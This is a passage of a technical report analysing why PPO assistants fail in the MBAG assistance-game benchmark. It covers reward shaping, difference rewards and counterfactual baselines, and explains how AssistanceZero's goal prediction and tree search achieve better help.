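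Doing better than 63% is also hard. Suppose there are six equally likely preferences, and the human has two buttons that only send a signal. The assistant has three actions. Action A satisfies preferences 1 to 3, B satisfies 4 to 6, and C satisfies 2 to 5. The players can use only two of these actions, because there are only two buttons. If they take the shortcut of starting with C, which satisfies the most preferences, and then adding A or B, they satisfy five of the six. Choosing A and B instead would satisfy all six.

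The *maximum coverage* problem is to choose a limited number of sets that together cover as many items as possible. Earlier work proved that guaranteeing more than $1 - 1/e$ of the best coverage is NP-hard. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that an efficient learning algorithm with a better guarantee could solve these hard cases. That would imply RP = NP, where RP is the class of yes-or-no problems that a fast randomized algorithm can solve without ever giving a false yes. Most computer scientists believe RP and NP are different.

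### Why "polynomial in $N$" doesn't help in MBAG

The algorithms' running time is polynomial in $N$, $M_H$, $M_A$ and $T$, which helps with a hundred preferences but not with $10^{400}$. A computer checking $10^{18}$ houses every second since the Big Bang would have checked fewer than $10^{36}$ by now. Specifying one of the houses takes only about 1,329 bits. A running time proportional to $N$ doubles with every extra bit, so a useful algorithm would need a running time that grows slowly with the number of bits.

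The formula for the shortfall, however, doesn't contain $N$. In this setting, more preferences require more computation but don't increase the guaranteed number of rounds needed to learn. The assistant only has to learn a good reply to each human action, and its own algorithm never uses a list of preferences. The numbers of actions matter much more. With about 12,000 actions per player, as in MBAG, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the guarantee would be uninformative until after about $10^{32}$ rounds, even with only two preferences.

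An assistant in MBAG doesn't have to list the possible houses either, because the reward is a sum over cells. To work out the average reward for placing stone in an empty cell, it needs only the probabilities of what that cell should hold. With ten probabilities for each of 1,100 cells, that makes 11,000 numbers, which a network can easily produce. These probabilities are enough to evaluate the next block, even though they leave out how cells depend on each other, such as when a house has a door in one of two places but not both.

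The theorems also describe a very different kind of help, in which the user's preference may change every round. In MBAG, the goal stays the same for up to 1,500 steps, evidence about it accumulates, and every block changes what the players can do next. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues list long interactions with a fixed preference as future work.

The 63% barrier does not explain PPO's failure either, because the human's policy in MBAG is fixed. When the human's policy is fixed and the preferences are few enough to list, the best reply in the one-round game is easy to compute. The barrier also depends on the human having too few signals. The difficulty would disappear if the human in the example had three buttons, one for each of the assistant's actions. The human in MBAG has many more chances to signal, since they place or break about 200 blocks per episode.

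### An experiment that varies only the goals

Laidlaw and colleagues changed the memory, the reward and the losses in their PPO experiments, but not the set of houses. To test whether the number of goals matters, one could train PPO assistants on 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and all of the training houses, with the same human model, reward and settings. Each assistant should be tested on houses from its training set and on new ones, because an assistant trained on ten houses might help well with those ten but badly with any other.

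The single house is the most informative case because the goal never changes, so the assistant can learn it from reward and doesn't need to infer it from the human. If PPO still learned to do nothing, the number of goals couldn't be the cause, and the most likely causes would be the shared reward or the training settings.

If PPO succeeded with one house and failed with 1,000, the result would be harder to interpret. In 4.9 million steps, the assistant would practise on the single house about 3,300 times but on each of the 1,000 houses only about three times. A second series of runs should therefore keep the amount of practice per house constant.

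Two further changes would separate the number of goals from the other explanations. The first would keep the 1,000 houses but use one of them in 90% of the episodes, which reduces the entropy from 10 bits to about 1.5. The second would keep the houses equally likely but give every block its own random material. The number of houses and the entropy would stay the same, but a stone in a wall would no longer help predict its neighbours' materials. If PPO learned to help with 1,000 ordinary houses but not with 1,000 randomized ones, the lack of shared structure would be the cause.

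## Can a different reward rescue PPO?

Laidlaw and colleagues tried to reduce the noise in PPO's reward and keep the assistant building. They changed what earns reward, added losses computed from the blueprint, and switched off parts of PPO. Their appendix lists 21 combinations of these changes. The best assistant from these built 7.2% of the house, compared with 2.2% for the plain assistant without memory and 27% for AssistanceZero.

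### Paying the assistant only for its own blocks

The simplest change is *own-action reward*, which counts only the assistant's own placing and breaking. The human's successes and mistakes then no longer change the assistant's return, and the assistant can't collect reward by standing idle while the human builds.

Without memory, the assistant's share rose from 2.2% to 3.5%, and the human model still needed 200 actions. An assistant that appears to be the same one scored 0.0% in the appendix, so a gain of 1.3 percentage points means little. Own-action reward removes all the noise that comes from the human's points, so the assistant should have improved a lot if that noise were the main reason for PPO's failure.

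### Training it to choose the right material

Laidlaw and colleagues then added a *block-placing loss*. When the assistant places a block in a cell that belongs to the house, this loss pushes the network towards the block type that the blueprint has there, so even a block of the wrong type provides some training signal. The weight of the loss falls steadily from 1 to 0 over the first 2 million steps, and the assistant learns without it for the remaining 2.9 million.

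This produced the 7.2% assistant. With its help, the human model needed 191 actions instead of 200, and the pair completed 74.1% of the house, compared with 70.8% for the human model alone. If a house takes 250 actions, the assistant contributed about 18. Roughly half of these replaced actions by the human model, and the other half completed more of the house.

The toy model from earlier, in which the assistant has to learn to copy the human's last block, shows why such a loss might help. There, $q$ is the probability of placing a block and $c$ is the probability that a placed block has the right type. The policy gradient on copying was $2q\,c(1-c)$. The block-placing loss adds

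$$q(1-c)$$

which is $1/(2c)$ times as large. At the start, with 40 block types, that makes it 20 times as strong. If training follows the sum of the two gradients exactly, the probability of placing a block falls from 50% to about 20% before it recovers. Without the loss, it fell to about one in 40 million.

The factor $q$ remains because the loss applies only when the assistant places something. The loss works by making the assistant learn faster while it is still placing things.

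This nearly removes the trap in the toy model, but the real assistant reached only 7.2%. One likely reason is that the toy assistant always builds in a cell that needs a block. In MBAG, the loss is zero whenever a block lands in a cell that should stay empty, so the assistant has to learn where to build from the reward alone. In a 250-block house, 77% of randomly placed blocks land in such cells, and an assistant that always knew the right material but chose its cells at random would still lose about 0.55 points per block.

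The block-placing loss also helped in only one combination. The table shows the share of the house that each assistant built when trained with only PPO's usual losses and the block-placing loss.

| Assistant | Without block-placing loss | With block-placing loss |
|---|---|---|
| No memory, own-action reward | 3.5 (main results) or 0.0 (appendix) | 7.2 |
| No memory, shared reward | 2.2 | 0.3 |
| Memory, own-action reward | not reported | 0.0 |
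| Memory, shared reward | 0.0 | −0.6 |

The 7.2% is the best of 21 results, and the best of many noisy results tends to be a lucky one. The assistant may still need all three changes at once, and a few more training runs with the same settings would show how much of the result was luck.

### Training it to predict the house

A *goal-prediction loss* trains the network to predict the block type in every cell of the blueprint. It still trains the network when the assistant has stopped placing blocks, so it should have been the more useful of the two losses.

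Adding this loss to the best setting lowered the assistant's share from 7.2% to 2.8%. The appendix has five pairs of assistants that differ only in this loss. The loss raised the score in two pairs, by at most 0.6 points, and lowered it in the other three, by 1.1 to 4.4 points.

The network's design may explain this. The network predicts the goal and chooses an action through separate outputs, and the action output doesn't receive the prediction as input, so better predictions don't necessarily lead to better actions. The two losses may also produce conflicting updates to the layers they share.

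### Removing parts of PPO

The worst assistant in the appendix had no memory and was trained with own-action reward and both extra losses, but without an entropy bonus. It was clearly worse than no assistant, scoring −14.4%, compared with 2.8% for the same assistant with the bonus. The assistant and the human model together completed only 62.4% of the house, and the human model needed 206 actions.

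The entropy bonus may not be essential. For an assistant with memory and otherwise identical settings, removing the bonus changed the score from −1.1% to 0.0%. With the shared reward, removing it made no visible difference. The collapse happened in one of four comparisons, so it could be a single bad training run.

Still, a score of −14.4% is odd, because an assistant that learns from its own points could avoid losing any by doing nothing. One possible explanation is the uncertain rule for blocks of the wrong type. If such a block earned 0 in training but counts as damage in the test, an assistant could learn to fill in walls with materials that might be wrong, which would lower its test score. Another possible explanation is that the assistant did well on the training houses but misjudged the new ones.

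Laidlaw and colleagues also tried PPO without the loss that trains the value function. Two assistants improved, by 1.9 and 1.4 points, and two got worse, by 2.8 and 3.9. An untrained value function is a poor baseline, so one would expect removing the loss to lower the scores. Perhaps it didn't do so consistently because the trained value function wasn't removing much noise either.

### Own-action reward changes the task

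Laidlaw and colleagues warn that rewarding the assistant only for its own actions no longer solves the assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain reward by preventing the human from taking actions so that it can take them itself.

Suppose the assistant is standing in a gap that the human wants to walk through. If the assistant stays there, the human has to go around and places 10 more correct blocks before time runs out. If it instead places a block that the blueprint requires but that closes off the human's other route, the human places only 7. If it steps out of the way, the human places 13. For simplicity, this example ignores discounting.

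| Assistant's action | Human's later points | Own-action reward | Change in shared total, compared with waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Place the block | 7 | +1 | −2 |
| Step aside | 13 | 0 | +3 |

Own-action reward ranks the most harmful action first and makes the most helpful one look worthless. The shared reward ranks the actions correctly, but PPO then has to detect each action's effect among all the other points the human earns.

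A less dramatic conflict probably comes up more often. Own-action reward gives one point for any correct block, even one the human was about to place. With the shared reward, the benefit of placing such a block comes from having it sooner. If the human would have placed it $k$ steps later and doesn't use the time saved for anything else, the gain is $1 - \gamma^k$. At $\gamma = 0.95$, that is 0.05 for a block the human would have placed on the next step and 0.95 for one they would have placed 60 steps later. Own-action reward gives the assistant no reason to prefer the second block, although placing it helps far more.

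The 7.2% assistant shows no sign of getting in the way. The human model took fewer actions, yet the pair finished more of the house. An assistant that mostly blocked the human would have reduced how much they finished. But this assistant was barely competent, and own-action reward becomes riskier as the assistant gets better at finding ways to earn it.

### Potential-based shaping

Some changes to a reward don't change which policy is best. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) studied *reward shaping*, which means adding extra rewards during training to guide the learner.

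Careless shaping can reward the wrong behaviour. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides also called *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives the example of a cyclist who loses 1 point per step and earns 100 for reaching a goal. To speed up learning, a designer adds 3 points for every step in the right direction. The cyclist now earns 2 points for a step forward and loses 1 for a step back, so it can gain points forever by going back and forth. In a real experiment, designers rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards a goal but didn't punish it for driving away, and it went round in circles near the start.

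The remedy is to give every state a number, called its *potential* $\Phi(s)$, and to add

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. If the cyclist's potential rises by 3 with each step towards the goal, a step back now costs an extra 3, which cancels the profit from the loop. Over a whole episode, nearly everything cancels in the same way:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1} F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_{T+1}) - \Phi(s_1)$$

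The learner can't influence the starting potential, and the other term disappears if the potential is zero at the end or the episode is long enough. The extra rewards therefore add the same amount to the score of every policy. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: unless one knows something more about the problem, any other kind of added reward may make a worse policy look best. (Multiplying all rewards by a positive number is harmless too.)

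In MBAG, the potential could depend on the hidden blueprint, because the program that computes the reward has access to it. The average starting potential would still be the same for every assistant policy. The human model is fixed, so the result for a single learner applies directly.

In fact, MBAG's reward already contains this kind of shaping. Take the potential to be minus the edit distance, $\Phi = -d$. The corrected reward can then be rewritten as

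$$d(s,\theta) - d(s',\theta) = \underbrace{\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)}_{\text{shaping}} \;-\; (1-\gamma)\,d(s',\theta)$$

Without the shaping, the reward at each step is a penalty of 0.05 for each action still needed to finish the house. This penalty alone would favour the same assistants, but a good block would only reduce it slightly on each later step. The shaping rewards a good block immediately, so adding another potential based on distance would help little.

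This also means that MBAG's reward has no loophole like the cyclist's. Some PPO assistants placed and broke the same block over and over, which looks like an attempt to exploit the reward. But suppose that the block is correct, so that placing it earns +1 and breaking it earns −1. An endless cycle is then worth

$$1 - \gamma + \gamma^2 - \gamma^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1+\gamma} = \frac{1}{1.95} \approx 0.51$$

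whereas placing the block once and leaving it is worth 1. The cycle beats doing nothing, but the assistant would earn almost twice as much by stopping after the first placement. These assistants had failed to learn what the reward favours.

A better potential than edit distance would estimate the reward still to come. Klassen notes that if $\Phi$ equals the value of each state under the best policy, every state in the shaped problem has a value of zero, which makes learning easy because the learner only has to compare immediate rewards. But computing that potential exactly means solving the original problem, so in practice the designer has to approximate it. For a robot crossing a grid, where 80% of attempted moves succeed, a reasonable approximation is $-d/0.8$, where $d$ is the distance to the goal. For an assistant, the approximation would have to account for what the human will do next.

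### Difference rewards

Own-action reward fails because it leaves out how the assistant affects the human. *Difference rewards* are meant to isolate an agent's contribution without that mistake. A difference reward is what the team earned minus what it would have earned if the agent had done something else.

Wolpert and Tumer (2001), in *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, developed the idea for large groups of learning programs. If every member receives the group's total score, each has a "signal-to-noise" problem, because its own effect is hard to see among everyone else's. Wolpert and Tumer therefore pay each member

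$$G(\text{everyone's moves}) - G(\text{the same moves, with this member's replaced by a fixed one})$$

where $G$ is the group's score. The subtracted part doesn't depend on what the member does. So if the others keep their moves fixed, a member can raise its own payoff only by raising the group's score. When the fixed move amounts to removing the member altogether, the payoff measures how much worse off the group would be without it. The researchers named it the *Wonderful Life Utility*, after the Frank Capra film.

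They tested such payoffs on a game in which each player picks a night of the week to visit a bar. A night is dull if too few people come and unpleasant if too many do. In their earlier work on this game, difference payoffs produced results that were sometimes orders of magnitude better than giving every player the total enjoyment as its payoff.

For an assistant, the obvious fixed move is to wait. But if we apply the formula to one step of MBAG at a time, we get a surprise. Each step's reward is the human's part plus the assistant's, $R^H + R^R$. The human's part is the same whether or not the assistant waits, and waiting earns the assistant nothing:

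$$\left(R^H + R^R\right) - \left(R^H + 0\right) = R^R$$

This is own-action reward. It guarantees that the assistant can't gain by hurting the team within a single step, but not over a whole episode. After the assistant blocks the human's route, the points the human loses are missing from both sides of every later subtraction, so they never reduce the assistant's reward.

To catch them, the comparison has to cover the future as well as the present step. It would compare the shared return after the assistant's action with the return if the assistant had waited for that step and then carried on as usual. In the example, this gives 8 − 10 = −2 for placing the block and 13 − 10 = +3 for stepping aside, the same as the last column of the table. Tumer and Agogino (2002) studied this kind of problem in *Time-Extended Payoffs for Collectives of Autonomous Agents*. They looked for payoffs over time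 that stay aligned with the group's score but still let each agent see its own effect.

PPO in MBAG lacked the information for such a comparison because it played each game forward only once, with no record of what the human would have done if the assistant had waited. The simulator could supply this, since the human model is a program and games can be restarted from a saved state. But at $\gamma = 0.95$, the first 60 steps carry about 95% of the weight, so each comparison would need around 60 extra steps of play. Doing this for all 4.9 million training steps would take nearly 300 million extra steps. The two futures would also differ partly by chance, so one comparison might not be enough.

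### Learning the comparison instead of simulating it

Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, replace the extra simulations with a prediction. Their method, COMA, trains a *critic*, a network that estimates the expected return $Q$ for a state and everyone's actions in it. In this report's notation, the assistant's advantage would be

$$A = Q(s, \theta, a^H, a^R) - \sum_{a} \pi_R(a \mid h)\, Q(s, \theta, a^H, a)$$

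The first term is the expected return after the action the assistant took. The sum is a *counterfactual baseline*, the average expected return over all actions the assistant might have taken, weighted by their probabilities, while the human's action stays the same. This avoids choosing a fixed move, such as waiting, for comparison. Because $Q$ predicts the whole return, it can include the effect of a blocked route on the human's later work.

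In the example, suppose the assistant waits with probability 0.8 and takes each of the other two actions with probability 0.1. The average return is then 0.8 × 10 + 0.1 × 8 + 0.1 × 13 = 10.1. The advantages are −0.1 for waiting, −2.1 for placing the block and +2.9 for stepping aside, so training would make the assistant more likely to step aside.

COMA's critic takes the other agents' actions as input and outputs a value for each action one agent could take. In MBAG, that would be about 12,000 outputs, compared with about 144 million for a critic with an output for every pair of actions. The critic is used only in training, so it can take the full state as input. If that state includes the blueprint, the critic is privileged. PPO's value function in MBAG predicted a single number from only what the assistant could see. It didn't take the human's current action as input or estimate values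 for actions the assistant didn't take.

Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on small battles in the video game StarCraft, where each unit sees only part of the field. It performed significantly better on average than other methods that combine policy gradients with a critic. But errors in the critic become errors in the advantages, and the critic could easily be wrong about actions that the assistant rarely takes. Castellini, Devlin and Oliehoek (2020), in *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients*, avoid learning $Q$ by applying the subtraction directly to a known reward function. MBAG's reward function is known, but applying the subtraction to it one step at a time would again remove the human's points and leave own-action reward.

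### Less noise may not be enough

Potential-based shaping and counterfactual baselines preserve the goal of training because they don't change the relative value of the assistant's actions, but this also limits how much they can help here. Under any policy, even a bad one, shaping lowers the value of every action in a given state by the same amount, $\Phi(s)$. The counterfactual baseline subtracts the same number whichever action the assistant takes, so its average effect on the policy gradient is zero.

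For an untrained assistant, a blind guess is therefore still worse than waiting, and in the toy model that was enough to stop it placing blocks even without noise. These methods could help an assistant learn to place a slightly favourable block, or to step aside, but only if it keeps trying long enough.

Combining potential-based shaping with difference rewards can help in other tasks. In *Potential-Based Difference Rewards for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues (2014) used knowledge of the task to shape difference rewards. They report that, in the best cases, agents learned 23.8 times faster or reached policies 196% better than with difference rewards alone. None of these tasks required agents to infer a hidden blueprint.

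For MBAG, a more promising experiment might use own-action reward only at the start of training. The reward could be $R^R + wR^H$, with $w$ rising from 0 to 1 as the block-placing loss fades out. The assistant would first practise building without noise from the human's points, then finish training on the true shared reward, which penalizes getting in the way. A second temporary loss could train it to choose the right cells. Laidlaw and colleagues don't report trying either idea.

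## Why does separating goal prediction from action work better?

PPO had to learn both what the human was building and how to help from the same noisy reward. *AssistanceZero*, which built 27% of the house with the same human model, separates these two tasks. A network learns from recorded play to predict the house and the human's next action. A search uses these predictions to compare possible actions, and the assistant's policy learns to copy the search's choices.

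### Four outputs and five losses

AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at Go and chess by playing against itself. AlphaZero combines a neural network with *Monte Carlo tree search* (MCTS), which simulates many possible sequences of moves. The network suggests promising moves and estimates how good each position is.

The search also requires a way to predict what each move leads to. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that AlphaZero relies on a perfect simulator of the rules, while its successor MuZero learns its own abstract model. An MBAG assistant has a simulator that can compute what any action does to the blocks, but not what the human will do next or whether an action will earn or lose a point. MuZero doesn't fit this problem without changes because, as Laidlaw and colleagues point out, it assumes that the agent sees the whole state and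 that each action has only one possible result.

AssistanceZero's network therefore has two outputs like AlphaZero's and two new ones. All four depend on the history so far.

| Output | What it predicts | What training compares it with | Weight in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | The assistant's best action | The result of the search | 1 |
| Value | The shared return from now on | The return that followed | 0.01 |
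| Goal | The block type in every cell of the house | The blueprint | 3 |
| Human action | What the human will do at this step | What the human did | 1 |

A fifth loss term discourages the goal predictions from drifting. For one step of play, the whole loss is

$$\begin{aligned} L = {} & D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi^{\text{MCTS}} \,\|\, \pi_w\right) + 0.01\,(V - G_t)^2 - 3\log \hat p(\theta \mid h_t) \\ & + \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}\left(\hat p(\theta \mid h_t) \,\|\, \hat p_{\text{old}}(\theta)\right) - \log \hat p(a^H_t \mid h_t) \end{aligned}$$

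The *KL divergence* $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and is zero if they are the same. $\hat p_{\text{old}}$ is the goal prediction the network made when the assistant originally played that step, and the weight $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 30 during training.

Laidlaw and colleagues added the drift penalty because the goal output overfitted to the houses it had seen most recently. Training draws on a *replay buffer* that holds only the last 262,144 steps, or 1,024 from each of the 256 parallel games. If most episodes run for 1,500 steps, the buffer covers roughly 430 houses at a time. The network trains on these houses over and over, which helps explain the overfitting.

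Suppose the network gave stone and wood equal probability for some cell when it played a step, and the blueprint has stone. Without the penalty, repeated training on that step would push the probability of stone towards 100%. At the final weights of 3 and 30, the two terms balance when the probability of stone is about 55%. The network can still learn a pattern that many houses share, but it gains little from memorizing one house.

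### One round of search

Before each action in training, the assistant runs 100 simulations. They build a tree whose nodes are possible histories, starting from the real one. Each simulation goes as follows:

1. **Choose an action for the assistant.** At a history $h$, the search picks the action $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(h,a) + \pi_w(a \mid h)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(h,b)}}{1 + N(h,a)}$$

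   where $N(h,a)$ is the number of earlier simulations that tried $a$ here, and $Q(h,a)$ is their average result, rescaled so that the worst result seen at this node is 0 and the best is 1.

2. **Sample an action for the human** from the network's prediction, and let the simulator work out what both actions do to the blocks.

3. **Estimate the reward** from the goal prediction.

4. **Repeat** until the simulation reaches a history that isn't in the tree yet. Add it, and run the network once to get its four outputs.

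5. **Back up the result.** The new history's value estimate, plus the discounted rewards on the way there, updates the average $Q$ of every action along the path.

The second part of the formula in step 1 favours actions that the policy likes or that the search has rarely tried. Here is an example with 16 earlier simulations and invented numbers:

| Action | Policy's probability | Times tried | $Q$ | Score |
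|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.6 | 11 | 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.6 × 4/12 = 0.70 |
| Walk left | 0.3 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.4 + 0.3 × 4/5 = 0.64 |
| Place stone | 0.1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 + 0.1 × 4/2 = 1.10 |

The search tries placing the stone again, even though the policy gave it the lowest probability, because the one earlier attempt went well. Suppose the stone is now worth +0.4 on average, the sampled human action is worth +0.8, and the network estimates a further return of 5 from the new history. This simulation contributes 0.4 + 0.8 + 0.95 × 5 = 5.95 to the average for placing the stone.

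After the last simulation, the assistant chooses each action with a probability proportional to $N^{1.5}$, where $N$ is the number of times the simulations tried that action. Two actions tried 60 and 40 times get probabilities of about 65% and 35%. The policy output learns to copy these probabilities.

MBAG has thousands of possible placements but only one way to wait, so Laidlaw and colleagues' search first picks a type of action, such as placing, breaking or moving up, and then, if necessary, a cell and a block type. It also adds random noise to the policy's probabilities at the root of the search tree, so that it sometimes tries actions to which the policy gives a very low probability.

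### Judging a block before the human moves

The reward in step 3 needs some care because the human's simulated action is also evidence about the house. Let $h'$ be the history after both players have acted. The obvious estimate uses the goal prediction at $h'$ for both players' points. Laidlaw and colleagues use it only for the human's points, and judge the assistant's action by the prediction at $h$, before the human has moved:

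$$\hat R = \sum_\theta R^H(s, a^H; \theta)\, \hat p(\theta \mid h') + \sum_\theta R^R(s, a^R; \theta)\, \hat p(\theta \mid h)$$

The example of the builder with three blocks in a row shows the difference. The builder is equally likely to be making a hut or a hall, and will lay a fourth block with probability 0.8 if the goal is a hall and 0.1 if it is a hut. Suppose the assistant considers placing the *fifth* block at the same moment.

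In 45% of simulations the human lays the fourth block, the hall's probability rises to 8/9, and the fifth block looks worth +7/9. In the other 55% the probability falls to 2/11, and the same block looks worth −7/11. The weighted average is zero, which the assistant can also calculate directly from its present belief as 0.5 − 0.5. But the simulated values have a standard deviation of 0.70, so the average of ten simulations would still have a standard error of about 0.22, which the direct calculation avoids.

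The same shortcut would be wrong for the human's points. The human's fourth block is worth 7/9 on average, because the human sees the blueprint and rarely lays that block unless it belongs there. Calculating from the earlier belief would give an average of zero. The assistant can't see the blueprint, so its choice of block gives no further information about whether the block belongs there.

The two estimates agree on average only if the predictions are consistent, meaning that the beliefs after each possible human action average out to the belief before it. Bayes' rule guarantees this, but a neural network only approximates the rule, so the two estimates can differ slightly.

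### How to add up $10^{400}$ houses

The formula for $\hat R$ contains sums over every possible house, but the assistant can avoid listing them because the points for placing a block depend on only one cell. Say the assistant considers placing type $k$ in the empty cell $i$. All the houses that have the same type in cell $i$ give the same reward, so we can group them together. Write $p_i(j)$ for the total probability of the houses with type $j$ there. The sum then has only ten terms:

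$$\sum_\theta R^R(s, a^R; \theta)\,\hat p(\theta \mid h) = \sum_{j=1}^{10} p_i(j)\, r(k,j) = 2p_i(k) - 1$$

where $r(k,j)$ is +1 if $j = k$ and −1 otherwise. The goal output therefore only has to produce the 11,000 probabilities counted earlier, ten for each cell. They are *marginal* probabilities, which means that each describes one cell on its own.

Suppose the network is 70% sure that a cell should hold stone. Placing stone then has an expected reward of 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4, which the search uses directly. PPO instead receives +1 seven times out of ten and −1 the other three, with a variance of $1 - 0.4^2 = 0.84$. Even without noise from the human, PPO would need about 21 such placements to reduce the standard error of the average reward to 0.2, half the expected reward.

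The search's estimate is only as good as the prediction, though. If the network gives a set of cells a 70% chance of being stone but only 45% of them are, the search will value a placement at +0.4 when it earns −0.1 on average, and running more simulations won't reveal the mistake. AssistanceZero replaces noise in the reward with possible errors in the goal prediction, which is worthwhile in MBAG because training can correct those errors directly from the blueprint.

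### When is a guess worth making?

If a correct block earns +1 and any other block −1, placing beats waiting when

$$2p - 1 > 0, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

So the assistant should place a block if it is more likely right than wrong. (If a wrong type in the right place earns 0, the guess only has to be more likely than an empty cell.)

Breaking a block that is already there earns $1 - 2p$ on average, where $p$ is the probability that the block belongs. This helps explain a behaviour in Laidlaw and colleagues' videos. The assistant has built the stone walls of a house one block too high, and when the human breaks one of the extra blocks, the assistant helps to break the others. If the human's action lowers $p$ for the rest of that row from, say, 0.7 to 0.2, the value of breaking each block rises from −0.4 to +0.6, so the assistant has a reason to break them without a special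 rule for corrections.

The 50% threshold considers only the immediate reward. Suppose that the human would have placed the same block $k$ steps later, and that someone would remove a wrong block after $m$ steps. If we ignore what else the players could do with their time, a right block gains $1 - \gamma^k$ and a wrong one loses $1 - \gamma^m$. The break-even confidence is then

$$p = \frac{1-\gamma^m}{(1-\gamma^k) + (1-\gamma^m)}$$

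When $k$ and $m$ are equal, the threshold is still 50%. But if the human is going to place the block in 5 steps anyway, and a mistake would stay for 20, the assistant should be at least 74% sure. If the human would take 20 steps and a mistake would stay for 5, 26% is enough. The search and the value output estimate the whole return, so in principle the assistant can learn to be more careful in the 74% case than in the 26% case.

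### Why the assistant doesn't stop trying for good

At the start of training, an AssistanceZero assistant has no more incentive to build than a PPO assistant, though the two later diverge. The AssistanceZero assistant's early predictions are poor, so the search assigns most placements a negative value, and the policy learns to avoid them.

The goal output learns from the blueprint at every step, even if the assistant never touches a block. At each step, PPO receives a single reward, while the goal output receives the right answer for 1,100 cells. Many of those answers are "air", and neighbouring cells often have the same answer, but together they still contain far more information about the house than one reward does.

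The policy can also change its mind quickly once the predictions are good enough. In the toy model of the assistant that learned to copy the human's last block, $q$ was the probability of placing a block and $c$ the probability of choosing the right type. The policy gradient on placing was $q(1-q)(2c-1)$, which almost vanishes when $q$ is tiny. AssistanceZero instead trains the policy to match the search. If the search places a block with probability $t$, one training step changes the weight $u$ in proportion to

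$$t - q$$

Suppose the assistant has almost stopped placing blocks, with $q$ at one in a million, but its predictions are now right 90% of the time. The policy gradient is 0.0000008. If the search recommends placing a block with probability 0.9, the new signal is 0.9, about a million times stronger. This works only if the search tries placing blocks, which is why the noise and the separate choice of action type matter.

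PPO with a goal-prediction loss was trained on the same answers from the blueprint, but nothing in its training turned better predictions into better actions. AssistanceZero does this with a search that calculates each action's value, assuming the predictions are right. The policy then learns from the result.

### The results

Laidlaw and colleagues tested AssistanceZero in the same way as PPO, with 1,000 new houses and the imitation-based human model.

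| Assistant | Overall goal % | Human actions | Assistant goal % |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8 ± 1.0 | 200 ± 3 | – |
| Best PPO | 74.1 ± 0.9 | 191 ± 3 | 7.2 ± 1.0 |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8 ± 0.9 | 158 ± 3 | 27.0 ± 1.5 |
| AssistanceZero, search off in the test | 80.2 ± 0.9 | 158 ± 3 | 27.3 ± 1.3 |

The three measures are roughly consistent. In a house that takes 250 actions, 27% is about 68 actions. That is close to the sum of the 42 actions the human model saved and the 22 or so needed for the additional 9% of the house that the pair completed. The assistant also learned from the true shared reward, whereas the best PPO assistant needed own-action reward.

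### Does the search itself matter?

The assistant performed no worse with search turned off, when it just follows its policy output. So AssistanceZero's advantage over PPO doesn't come from searching during the test. (With search on, it used 20 simulations per action, about as many as an older graphics card can run in real time.) But the policy had learned by copying searches of 100 simulations, so we can't tell from this result whether training would have worked without them.

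Experiments with MuZero suggest that search can matter a lot in training even if it adds little afterwards. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, switched off different uses of search in eight tasks, including Go, two Atari games and the control of simulated bodies. They scored the results so that a random policy gets 0% and the full method gets 100%. These are the medians:

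| Where the program used the full search | Score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (it looked only one step ahead) | 46.7% |
| To compute what the policy should copy | 68.5% |
| To choose actions during training | 66.7% |
| Both of these, but not in the test | 90.3% |
| Everywhere | 100% |

Search at test time was crucial in only a couple of these tasks, one of them Go. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), which introduced MuZero, also reports that search clearly outperformed the policy alone throughout training in one Atari game, Ms. Pacman. AssistanceZero shows no such gap. Its policy may have learned everything that a 20-simulation search can find, or so few simulations may add little when there are so many possible actions.

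The search probably doesn't look far ahead in training either, since 100 simulations have to cover many actions by the assistant and replies by the human. This may not be a serious limitation. Hamrick and colleagues found that searching only two steps ahead in training gave reasonable results even in Go. In MBAG, searching one step ahead is enough to show that a block within reach is worth placing if it's probably part of the goal. Walking is harder to evaluate because it brings no reward until the assistant arrives. For walks longer than the search covers, the assistant has to rely on its value output, which is trained on the same noisy returns as PPO's.

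### Memory and the drift penalty

Laidlaw and colleagues also removed two parts of AssistanceZero, one at a time. They probably used only 100 episodes for each test, so the error bars are wider.

| Version | Overall goal % | Human actions | Assistant goal % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 77.5 ± 3.2 | 154 ± 9 | 25.2 ± 4.6 |
| Without the drift penalty | 76.8 ± 2.6 | 167 ± 10 | 18.1 ± 5.1 |
| Without memory | 69.0 ± 3.6 | 192 ± 11 | −0.6 ± 5.2 |

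The penalty seems to help, but the evidence is weak. The assistant's share differs by 7.1 points, with an uncertainty of 6.9, and the overall goal percentage hardly changed.

Memory had a much larger effect. Without it, AssistanceZero helped no more than the failed PPO assistants, even though it still had the search and the blueprint labels. PPO, if anything, did slightly better without memory, possibly because it trained its memory only through the noisy reward, while AssistanceZero's goal and human-action losses directly train the memory to keep useful evidence.

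Laidlaw and colleagues expected memory to help because the assistant can't see the goal, but the score's drop from about 27% to zero is still surprising. Even without memory, the network's input includes every block and who last changed each cell, which should be enough to continue a half-finished floor. The missing evidence doesn't seem important enough to explain the whole drop. The version without memory also has two fewer layers, and its training run may have been unlucky. A few repeat runs would help settle this.

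### What the comparison with PPO leaves mixed together

AssistanceZero clearly works better than PPO in these experiments, but it differs from PPO in several ways at once.

| | Best PPO assistant | AssistanceZero |
|---|---|---|
| Planning in training | None | 100 simulations per action |
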